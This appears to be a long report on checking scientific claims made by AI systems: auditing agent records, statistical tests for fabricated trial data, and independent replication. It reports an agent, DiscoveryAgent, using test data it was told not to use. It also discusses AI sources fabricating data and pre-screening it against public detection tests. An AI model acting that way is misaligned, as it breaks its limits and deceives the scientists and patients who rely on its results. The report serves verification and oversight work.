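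The errors that auditors missed show why the organisation of a record matters. One altered claim raised the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary in Kosmos's notebooks only pointed to the output containing the true figure. The coding agent's altered report lacked a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the best model and to test it. All three auditors missed this omission. The evidence was in the logs, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

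Queen and colleagues designed the record that performed best and used their own auditor to read it, so an outside replication would be useful. They found the same ordering after controlling for the type and difficulty of the altered claims. They caution that the test measures whether auditors can find errors in a record and provides little evidence about whether the science is correct. Every altered claim contradicted something in the files, so the auditor, like the provenance checker, would miss a figure that an agent had also falsified in its files.

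### Whether access or skill makes the difference

The experiments with human reviewers, the invented papers and the star classifiers used different errors and measures, so comparing their detection rates cannot show whether access or skill matters more. The best evidence is a comparison within Queen and colleagues' test, which kept the auditor's model and the altered claims the same. Taking away the record lowered the score from 0.965 to 0.268, and skill can't explain that difference.

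The auditor's skill mattered when the record was harder to search. Two other versions of the auditor, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, came close to GPT-5.6-Sol on DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints but fell further behind on the notebooks and logs. A well-organised record therefore seems to make up for some lack of skill, presumably because the auditor needs less effort to find the relevant file.

Access is not much use to a person without the time to use it. Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and the code, and found one planted error between them. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor to question about it, and found an average of 3.5 each. With four people in each group, the size of this advantage is very uncertain. Because the second group had both the record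 and the auditor, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Participants with the AI auditor reported 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real but unplanted errors. In one session, a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the auditor's objection, and the auditor withdrew it. Someone who accepted every objection would have reported a false error.

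AI reviewers may have less need to retrieve cited papers when they already know the literature. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested twelve AI reviewers on these and measured false alarms on clean copies. Their own system, Skepthical, retrieves the cited papers, checks the mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test numerical claims. It led on citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the machine-learning literature better.

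That substitution works for a citation, because the cited paper is public and a model may have been trained on it, but it does not work for the results of a new experiment.

### Errors that the experimenters chose

Detection rates from planted errors would be most useful if a checker could apply them to errors that nobody planted. Suppose a laboratory hides ten errors in the write-up of C-17, and a reviewer finds eight of them along with four unplanted errors. If unplanted errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer found about 80% of them too. The write-up therefore had about five unplanted errors, and about one is still undetected.

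The estimate depends on that assumption, and the experimenter's choice of errors can greatly change the detection rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was so basic that the AI models caught every error, so the test could not compare them. To make the errors hard enough, the experimenters had to delete text as well as change it. In one paper, they removed the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. The star-classification test also involved a deletion, and no auditor noticed that the warning was missing.

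Many planted errors are contradictions, which are easy to create and score. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a paper's abstract and results both reported a 2.25-fold increase in speed, and the experimenters changed the figure in the abstract to 2.5. A careful reader can catch this without knowing the subject. Such an error is a good model of a hasty slip but not of deliberate deception.

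If the reviewer who found eight of the ten planted errors in C-17's write-up can't detect a certain kind of error, the estimate of remaining errors will be the same whether one error of that kind is left or twenty. Experiments with sabotaged research come closer to testing whether reviewers miss whole kinds of error, though the saboteur may be less capable than the source a checker has to worry about.

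There is some evidence that auditors with a good record can find problems that nobody planted. An AI auditor examining DiscoveryAgent's protein research traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the agent had been told not to use. Because the system had recorded the download, Queen and colleagues were able to restore the last checkpoint before it, block the sources and rerun the later rounds.

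## Lessons from detecting fabricated clinical studies

Fabricated clinical trials are a harder test for a checker than errors planted by a friendly experimenter, because the people who invented the trials wanted to get them past journals and often did. Since about 2012, a small group of doctors and statisticians has caught many of these trials, sometimes using only the published tables. Their methods mostly detect traces that careless people leave, so it's unclear how well those methods would work against an AI system.

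### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose a report on C-17 states that 20 patients rated their breathlessness in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.47. Twenty whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the average has to be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50. No set of answers gives 3.47, so the reported average must be wrong.

Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced this check in *The GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means). It works best on small groups. If a paper gives averages to two decimal places for *N* people, only about *N* of the 100 two-digit endings can occur. A made-up average for 20 people therefore has an 80% chance of failing. For 75 people the chance is 25%, although six made-up averages would still produce at least one failure 82% of the time. From 100 people upwards every ending is possible, so the test can't detect made-up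 averages. For percentages with one decimal place, the limit is 1,000 people. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

Brown and Heathers applied the GRIM test to 71 psychology papers with suitable data and found at least one impossible average in 36 of them. They asked for the data behind 21 papers, received nine datasets and confirmed a reporting error in every case. A failed GRIM test is therefore very good evidence that something in a paper is wrong. It is much weaker evidence of fraud, since presumably far fewer than half of the papers used invented data. A pass is even weaker evidence that the data are real, because anyone who makes up 20 answers and calculates their average in a spreadsheet will get a possible one.

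### Reconstructing the data behind a summary

An average that passes GRIM may still be incompatible with other reported numbers. In *Recovering data from summary statistics*, Heathers, Anaya and colleagues (2018) describe SPRITE, a program that searches for datasets with a given average and standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are).

Suppose 20 patients rate a symptom from 1 to 5, and the paper reports an average of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 1.10. The average is possible, since 24/20 = 1.20. SPRITE might start with sixteen 1s and four 2s, which have the right average but a standard deviation of only 0.41. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, changing the spread but not the average, to try to match the reported standard deviation. No match is possible in this case, because the most spread-out answers with this average are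 nineteen 1s and one 5, and their standard deviation is only 0.89.

Other details in a paper can further narrow what the data could have been. Heathers and colleagues examined a study of comfort food which reported that 77% of the men had rated steak 4 or 5 out of 5, but that the men's average rating was 3.2. That average is impossibly low, because even if all of those men had answered 4 and everyone else had answered 1, it would have been about 3.3.

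Some datasets are possible but hard to believe. In another study from the same laboratory, 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. For that to be true, at least one child must have taken about 40 carrots. A later correction explained that these were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, which makes the numbers far more plausible. So SPRITE had exposed a real fault in the paper, but this particular one was a missing description. (The journal later retracted the paper for another reason.)

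### Groups that are too alike or too different

A checker usually cannot know what a trial's results should look like, because the trial is run to find that out. Carlisle (2020) points out in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* that the exception is the table of baseline measurements, such as age and weight, that doctors take before treatment starts. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, any baseline difference between the groups is due to chance, so the p-values for those differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

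John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, developed a test based on this fact. It calculates a p-value for each baseline measurement and combines them into one. Suppose a trial of C-17 reports five measurements, and on each one the groups are so similar that chance would produce a bigger difference 90% of the time. That is unremarkable for one measurement. To combine all five, the test converts each into a standard score, here −1.28, adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number:

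5 × (−1.28) / √5 ≈ −2.87.

Chance alone produces a score that low in only about one in 500 trials. A fabricator who wants the groups to look well balanced can easily make them too similar. Groups that are too different are also suspicious, because they suggest that the randomisation failed or never happened.

The method has exposed serious fraud. Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026). *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* (Association of Anaesthetists) describes a later case in which the World Health Organization had used a group's papers in its guidelines on giving oxygen during surgery. Journals have since retracted those papers.

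But honest trials fail this test too. Klang and Olsson applied it to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found that 26.2% had extreme results, when chance would produce 10%. Reporting mistakes could account for about a fifth of the extreme results. A common mistake is to confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so ordinary differences between groups look ten times too large relative to the reported spread.

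Related measurements are another problem, because the calculation treats each one as separate evidence. If the five measurements in the C-17 trial all rose and fell together, their similarity would be a single coincidence with a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 500. When Klang and Olsson assumed a moderate correlation of 0.4 between all the measurements in each trial, the share of extreme results fell to 17.1%. At 0.8 it fell to 9.2%, which eliminated the excess. Correlations that strong across a whole table are unlikely, but nobody can tell from the published summaries how strong they were.

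A tiny p-value does not establish fraud. PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a combined p-value below 10<sup>−21</sup>. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it, but Carlisle treats it as a case of error.

### Reading the data row by row

A paper typically gives ten baseline averages, but a spreadsheet of individual participant data, with one row per person, contains thousands of values. Inventing that many values by hand without leaving a pattern is much harder. Carlisle colours the cells by value so that repeats stand out. He plots each column in its original order, looks separately at the digits after the decimal point, and sorts the rows in different ways. He also calculates how often chance would produce the repeated sequences he finds.

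Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. He could see its copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some of their patients, but with different ages, heights or weights. He noticed this only when he looked at all three spreadsheets together.

Summaries occasionally contain very clear patterns. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and the numerator was always even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance of that would be about 1 in 4 billion. But such cases were rare in Carlisle's audit of the 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020.

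He had individual data for 153 of those trials and found false data in 67 (44%). Among the 373 trials for which he had only summaries, he found false data in six (2%). He classed 40 of the 153 (26%) as "zombie" trials, meaning he thought the false data were bad enough to require retraction, compared with three of the 373 (1%).

Several later papers report that 26% of the trials were fabricated, which is a stronger claim than Carlisle made. He called a trial a "zombie" when he thought its authors had been either dishonest or incompetent. "False data" is broader still and includes impossible values and wrong calculations. The journal published two of the trials after helping their authors correct what seemed to be honest mistakes.

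The 44% is not an estimate for medical trials in general either. At first Carlisle asked for data only when a trial looked suspicious, and he made 16 such requests. From March 2019 the journal routinely requested data from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. He still found false data in about 43% of the spreadsheets after that, so his early suspicions don't explain the high rate, though the choice of countries might.

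A more basic objection is that Carlisle made all the judgements himself, knowing who the authors were and where they worked. He concedes that his paper "records my opinion" and wonders whether his experience with some countries made him look harder at their trials. He published his reasons for each trial so that readers could disagree. He also didn't notice repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. A scientist who unknowingly submits data that an AI system invented would be in the same position.

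These objections make the exact percentages uncertain, but they can hardly explain the gap between 44% and 2%. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, a later study of trials submitted to the same journal, Bramley (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the value of individual data. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to tell apart from the rest. Identifying them often depended on individual data, which readers can rarely get after publication.

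### Fourteen trials with one author in common

Without individual participants' data, investigators have to rely on the published papers. Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues (2024) describe such an investigation in *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials*. It began when researchers reviewing treatments for anaemia in pregnancy noticed that two trials had strangely similar tables. The trials tested different treatments, one in 66 women and the other in 120, but 27 baseline values and 38 outcome values were identical.

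Mol and colleagues then collected all 14 randomised trials they could find by the two papers' shared author. Another two trials shared 17 values, and one study had appeared in two journals under almost the same title. Some tables contained suspiciously neat sequences. In one four-group trial, the numbers of women whose waters had broken early were 20, 21, 22 and 23, and the numbers with threatened early labour were 16, 17, 18 and 19.

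They also compared the baseline p-values with the pattern found in a large number of genuine trials. This avoids some of the objections to Carlisle's method, because genuine trials also contain rounded numbers and related measurements. The 13 trials that the author had led differed clearly from the genuine ones (p = 0.0007), but the evidence was much weaker without the trials that had similar tables (p = 0.02).

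The author replied that the data were lost and that busy clinicians had no more time to respond. Journals have retracted five of the papers, two of them 30 months after Mol and colleagues raised their concerns. Six other journals were still investigating after more than a year. Mol and colleagues conclude only that there may be integrity problems, because nobody has seen the original data.

The duplicated tables were the most convincing evidence, and a reader could find them only by comparing papers. For three of the trials, the paper alone contained too little evidence to justify writing to the journal. A fabricator who made up new numbers each time would have left much less evidence.

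### Checklists for suspicious trials

Most people who rely on clinical trials can't spend a day checking each one. Systematic reviewers, who combine all the trials on a question, need a quicker method, and missing a bad trial can have serious consequences. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,095 combined analyses that included retracted trials. In 8.4% of them, the retracted trials had changed the direction of the result.

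The TRACT checklist, from Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023) in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials*, has 19 items. They include whether the trial was registered before it began, how fast it recruited patients, and whether implausibly few dropped out. If most items raise major concerns, the checklist recommends a fuller investigation that includes the individual participant data.

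In the pilot, people who assessed the same papers gave the same yes-or-no answer 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so two assessors could easily reach different conclusions about a trial. Users have also had to choose their own pass marks. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* (2025) describes its pass mark as arbitrary. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a 2026 analysis of a fertility treatment, reviewers applied the checklist to 14 trials that had not shared individual data, and all of them failed. Most of the problems concerned registration, sample size or the main outcome. Those are good reasons for caution, but an honest trial can have the same faults, and a fabricator can easily register a trial in advance.

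INSPECT-SR is a newer checklist with wider support. To develop it, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024) first surveyed 71 experts, as reported in *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies*. The survey produced a list of 116 possible checks, and many of the experts were unfamiliar with the statistical ones. The final version, published in *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), keeps 21. A reviewer looks for retractions, problems with registration or ethical approval, copied text or figures, and implausible or impossible results, including the kind that GRIM detects. The reviewer then rates each trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and leaves out those with serious concerns.

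Forty people tried a draft of INSPECT-SR, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 thought their judgements were reasonable. That shows the checklist is usable, but nobody checked whether the judgements were right. Neither checklist appears to have a published estimate of how many fabricated trials it catches. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against comparing INSPECT-SR's results with retractions, because many bad trials are never retracted and the decision to retract is partly arbitrary. Their advice is reasonable, but it leaves no obvious way to measure the checklist's accuracy. One alternative would be to give reviewers a mixture of genuine trials and trials that researchers had invented for the purpose.

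Screening can still change medical conclusions. Mo and colleagues describe a review of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19, whose reviewers used a similar checklist to exclude more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining trials showed no clear reduction in deaths.

### When an AI system invents the data

Human fabricators copy blocks of cells because typing thousands of numbers is tedious, and they produce neat sequences because people are bad at imitating chance. A computer program has neither problem because it can draw as many new values as required from a realistic distribution. It can also calculate every average correctly.

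An early clinical dataset fabricated with AI was easy to expose. In 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to create a fake dataset that favoured one kind of corneal transplant over another. *Nature* asked the statisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the file. They found that many patients had a recorded sex that didn't match their first name, and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Eye measurements taken before and after the operation were also uncorrelated, though in real patients they usually correlate.

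The model that made these mistakes dates from 2023 and had no help avoiding them. By July 2026, Mo and colleagues were warning that plausible data with correctly calculated statistics would pass GRIM, SPRITE and Statcheck, a program that recalculates published p-values. They infer this from how the tests work and give no measured pass rate for AI-made datasets. Wilkinson and colleagues leave open whether fabricators could use language models to get around INSPECT-SR, and call for research on it.

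AI helps investigators too. Image-analysis programs can compare figures across millions of papers, and *How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, 2026) notes that AI can find tiny duplications in chemical spectra as well as invent convincing raw data. Other software looks for hospitals whose data differ from the rest of the trial. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints, which makes such software. But the comparison requires several hospitals, and all the problematic trials in Bramley's study came from single centres.

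Mo and colleagues expect detection and evasion to develop together, making any single kind of screening less effective over time. Fabricators have an advantage because they can run the best-known tests, which are public, before submitting anything. Mo and colleagues recommend using AI to decide which trials people should examine first and leaving the final decision to people.

AI can also introduce false data into a study that began with real measurements. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) reports that the computational biologist Thomas Burger considers it relatively safe to let AI suggest a drug candidate that a laboratory will then test. Burger sees more risk in letting AI fill in missing measurements or process raw signals, because it may strengthen or distort a signal without researchers noticing. If that happened to the collagen readings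 for C-17, the 40% reduction might not be real, even though the cells and the experiment were.

### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test should reassure a checker depends on how many fabricated datasets would also pass it. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 30% chance that a dataset is fabricated, and that 95% of real datasets pass a certain test. If 40% of fabricated datasets pass, Bayes' rule gives

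P(fabricated after a pass) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 15%.

The test has halved the probability of fabrication. But if 99% of fabricated datasets pass, the same formula gives a probability of about 31%, slightly higher than before the test.

Carlisle's audit gives a real pass rate for his baseline test. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 (84%) had a combined p-value above 0.01, the threshold below which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had started investigations. The table shows the results for all three pass rates.

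| Share of fabricated datasets that pass | Probability of fabrication after a pass | Probability of fabrication after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 84% |
| 84% | 27% | 58% |
| 99% | 31% | 8% |

The middle row is only a rough guide because false data are not always fabricated and because low p-values prompted many of Carlisle's early requests for spreadsheets. Still, passing the baseline test would lower a checker's suspicion only from 30% to 27%.

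The last row shows what could happen if an AI system tested its own fabrications and discarded the ones that failed. A failed test would then be evidence against fabrication, because honest people make mistakes in 5% of datasets and the AI system leaves them in only 1%. A failure would still give the checker a definite problem to investigate, because an impossible average is wrong whoever reported it. The checker shouldn't rely on that average until somebody explains it. A passed test may give almost no information.

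Running more tests of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. If 40% of fabricated datasets pass each of three independent tests, a dataset that passes all three has only a 3% chance of being fabricated. If 99% pass each one, the chance is 33%, because the tests reject more real datasets than fabricated ones.

Researchers have been too quick to treat published trials as genuine when a statistical check found no sign of a problem. Levayer and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in trials from several spine journals and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. A reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025), argues that published data alone can't establish either the presence or the absence of fraud. That seems right, particularly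 since a fabricator can produce a convincing baseline table without treating any patients.

### Records outside the source's control

All of these tests check whether a dataset looks real. Comparing it with records that the source didn't produce is a stricter test, because every value has to match a particular patient on a particular day. Suppose the AI system supplies a spreadsheet from a trial of C-17 with each patient's haemoglobin, a routine blood measurement. The checker picks ten patients at random and asks the hospital laboratory for their results. If each result could plausibly be any of 20 values, an AI system that invented the spreadsheet would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of matching all ten, even if it had complete data on how haemoglobin varies in the population.

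In practice, honest records contain typing errors, and a source might have corrupted some of the laboratory's files. Suppose that 95% of real datasets pass the comparison, as do 1% of completely invented ones. A pass would then lower the probability of fabrication from 30% to less than 0.5%. Drug regulators' inspectors make such comparisons when they visit trial sites.

The comparison, like the random audit of C-17's spreadsheet, is much weaker when only a few values are false. If the AI system had altered 5% of the patients' results, 20 randomly chosen records would all match about 36% of the time, and a pass would only lower the probability from 30% to about 14%. The checker could do better by comparing every record electronically, or at least every record that affects the main result.

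It also matters who keeps the records. A source with access to the laboratory's database can change the original records to match its reported results. A "raw data" file written by the AI system offers no more protection than the spreadsheet, for the same reason that a provenance check on an AI-written paper can't detect a false log. The hospital's own copy is useful because the AI system would have had to alter the hospital's records as well.

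## Independent replication and laboratory tests

A checker who can't see a hospital's records can still repeat the experiment. If an outside laboratory makes C-17, adds it to its own lung cells and also sees collagen fall by 40%, the new readings support the claim even if nobody measured the numbers in the AI's spreadsheet. They don't show that the AI was honest, because an AI that invented its data and happened to guess right would pass too. A successful repeat is therefore a reason to believe the claim about C-17, but not the AI's next ten claims.

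### What keeps a repeat independent

The source can influence a repeat in several ways, most obviously by supplying the compound. If the AI's developer sends a vial labelled C-17, a successful repeat shows only that something in the vial lowers collagen. The laboratory should make the compound itself from the published structure, then confirm what it has made, usually with nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry, which reveal a molecule's structure and weight. AI systems can already interpret these readings. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5, given a contract laboratory's raw files, calculated a purity of 96.4%; the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. But if Claude had also proposed the compound, someone else would need to interpret the files.

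Before starting, the laboratory should write down the doses, the number of dishes and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise either side can explain away an awkward result.

The person who measures the collagen also shouldn't know which dishes contain C-17. Suppose a colleague prepares eight coded vials, four with C-17 and four with plain solvent. Four vials can be chosen from eight in 70 ways, so if C-17 does nothing, the chance that its four vials give the four lowest readings is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, regardless of what the person measuring hoped to find.

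The analysis needs the same protection. If a laboratory sends its readings to the AI system that proposed C-17, the test is no longer independent of that system. Having another copy of the same model analyze the readings is not much better.

### Why reanalysis is not enough

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that reanalysing existing data cannot settle an empirical claim. On this view, having several AI systems reanalyse C-17's spreadsheet is no substitute for new measurements, though it costs far less. When an AI agent writes software, each version either passes its tests or fails them, so repeated attempts eliminate wrong programs. Repeated reanalysis of a dataset has no such check. Each new choice of model or subgroup can add another explanation that fits the data, and only an experiment designed to distinguish between the explanations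 can rule out the wrong ones.

Fa and Culjak demonstrated the problem with data from a US health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and told another to find no association. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found no association (p = 0.855).

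These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. Still, someone who read only the first report would come away with a different impression from someone who read only the second, and neither would have seen anything that looked improper.

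Fa and Culjak propose that every AI-assisted claim come with the best available attempt to refute it, and that journal reviewers use agents to try to refute a paper's main claim. They point to POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests a hypothesis could fail and uses e-values to combine their results. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it has only worked on existing databases. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until somebody runs a real experiment.

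This is a good standard for a source that is honest but too eager. A dishonest source could deliberately pick refutation attempts that its claim would survive, so the checker has to choose them. Fa and Culjak also expect agents to run automated laboratories eventually, which they consider the only robust way to close the gap between analysis and verification. That would help an honest agent correct itself. But an agent that controls the robots and instruments also controls the evidence, so a checker who doubts its honesty would need a laboratory that the agent does not control.

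### How often published findings repeat

A failed repeat is hard to interpret because so much published science fails to replicate. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its overall results in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the obstacles included poorly documented methods, data and materials that the original researchers did not share, and technical problems during the experiments.

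The original papers reported 97 positive findings whose statistical significance could be compared directly with the repeats. In the repeats, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction, when about 87% should have been if the repeats had been consistent with the originals. Another 48 showed no clear effect, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Across all the positive findings, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

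Skipping this step can lead to expensive clinical trials of drugs that don't work. The same paper describes how the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model in which earlier research had reported benefits, and none of them worked. Eight of those compounds also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative studied experiments that used three common methods, including the MTT assay, which estimates how many cells are alive from a colour change. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, a 2025 preprint, reports that 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. An independent committee considered only 96 of the replications valid, so about a third of the checks were unusable. The valid ones covered 47 experiments, and between 15% and 45% of these replicated,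 depending on the criterion. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the replications, and the original readings varied much less.

The largest recent results come from SCORE, a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Other researchers reviewed each protocol before the work began. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

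SCORE also applied 13 definitions of success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A source that chose the definition after seeing the data could therefore count many failures as successes, so the laboratory's plan for C-17 has to state one in advance.

### What a failed repeat says about honesty

Honestly reported findings fail to replicate partly because journals prefer significant results. Suppose a compound really lowers collagen by 20%, and a small experiment measures this with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The result is statistically significant only if the measured drop is at least 19.6%, which happens about 52% of the time. If researchers publish only the significant results, the average published drop is nearly 28%. An exact repeat of a published experiment fails to reach significance 48% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake or lies.

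A larger replication helps, but the checker has to plan it for the right effect size. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting a 28% drop has only about a 65% chance of detecting the true drop of 20%. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but the true effects may be much smaller and therefore harder to detect.

Conditions can also differ in ways that nobody expected to matter. SCORE's researchers had to consider whether a replication of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus should use Obama again or the current president. A laboratory testing C-17 must similarly choose whose lung cells to use, and the compound might work only in cells from some patients.

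Bayes' rule shows how little a failure reveals about honesty. If 2% of claims are fabrications that never replicate, and half of all honest claims replicate, a failure raises the probability of fabrication only to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 4%.

A checker can refuse to give C-17 to patients without knowing why the effect failed to appear. The reason matters more when deciding whether to trust the source's other results, but it is hard to establish because a dishonest source can offer the same excuses as an honest one. If the source's write-up leaves out details that a laboratory needs, the checker should treat the claim as untested instead of guessing at the method.

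### AI proposals in the laboratory

Several AI systems have produced proposals that people then tested in the laboratory, but researchers involved in the projects ran most of the tests. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, suggested compounds for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that the study's researchers tested selected compounds on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the leukaemia lines and less active against two others.

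A separate study used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a condition related to the one C-17 is meant to treat. The researchers tested 25 drugs in organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that reproduce some features of human liver. Two of the three drugs the AI recommended significantly reduced fibrosis. This is encouraging, but three drugs are far too few to estimate how often the system is right. In both studies, the researchers who used the AI also tested its suggestions.

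Anthropic's molecular-biology laboratory announced its first result on 23 September 2026. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours and sent 19 reports to human scientists. One report described an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, found in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a run of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

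Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that cells transcribe the repeats into distinct short RNAs. They also found these RNAs in published data from another virus, where they made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. If other researchers collected those data for their own purposes, this second finding is the more independent one, although Anthropic still chose and analysed the data. Anthropic acknowledges in its preprint that its team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and the company does not know what the system does.

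Some biologists accused Anthropic of overstating the result. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and notes that the enzymes were already known. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that a researcher in Copenhagen says he had described the pattern earlier in unpublished doctoral work. If he is right, the discovery is less new but the pattern is more credible, because somebody saw it without Claude's help. A laboratory test couldn't have settled whether the discovery was new, because that depends on what other people have already found.

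In another project, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, and Anthropic had two outside companies make and test them in the laboratory. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that designs worked against 14 of 15 targets. When the models worked on all 15 targets in one session, 26.7% of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview succeeded, as did 22.6% of those by Opus 4.8. Anthropic puts the usual success rate in the field at 10–15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

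This is better evidence than an in-house test, because the companies produced the proteins themselves from Claude's sequences. But they were Anthropic's partners, and one of them, Adaptyv Bio, sells this kind of testing and publicised the results with Anthropic. Adaptyv also released the sequences and experimental data, so a laboratory with no connection to either company can make the same proteins and test whether they bind. Until more laboratories do that, it seems fair to call the cycle from AI hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal", as Zitnik does.

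### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

Outsiders closely examined one AI-driven laboratory, the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders and software decides whether the product is the intended compound. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced the lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

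The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, which measures how a powder scatters X-rays at different angles, to identify its products. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software can compare it with the pattern expected from the target compound. But different arrangements can give almost identical patterns, and a mixture of two known compounds can look like a single new one.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the published results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered version, two metals that have separate, fixed positions in the predicted crystal might instead be scattered randomly over those positions. X-ray measurements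 may not show the difference if the metals have similar numbers of electrons.

Leeman and colleagues also criticised the logic of the test. If a laboratory heats three elements *X*, *Y* and *Z* to try to make *XYZ*, a good match between the measured pattern and the one expected for *XYZ* is not enough. The laboratory should also check whether known compounds such as *XY* and *YZ*, or leftover ingredients, explain the measured pattern just as well. This applies Fa and Culjak's argument to laboratory synthesis, and the same rule is useful for checking any AI proposal.

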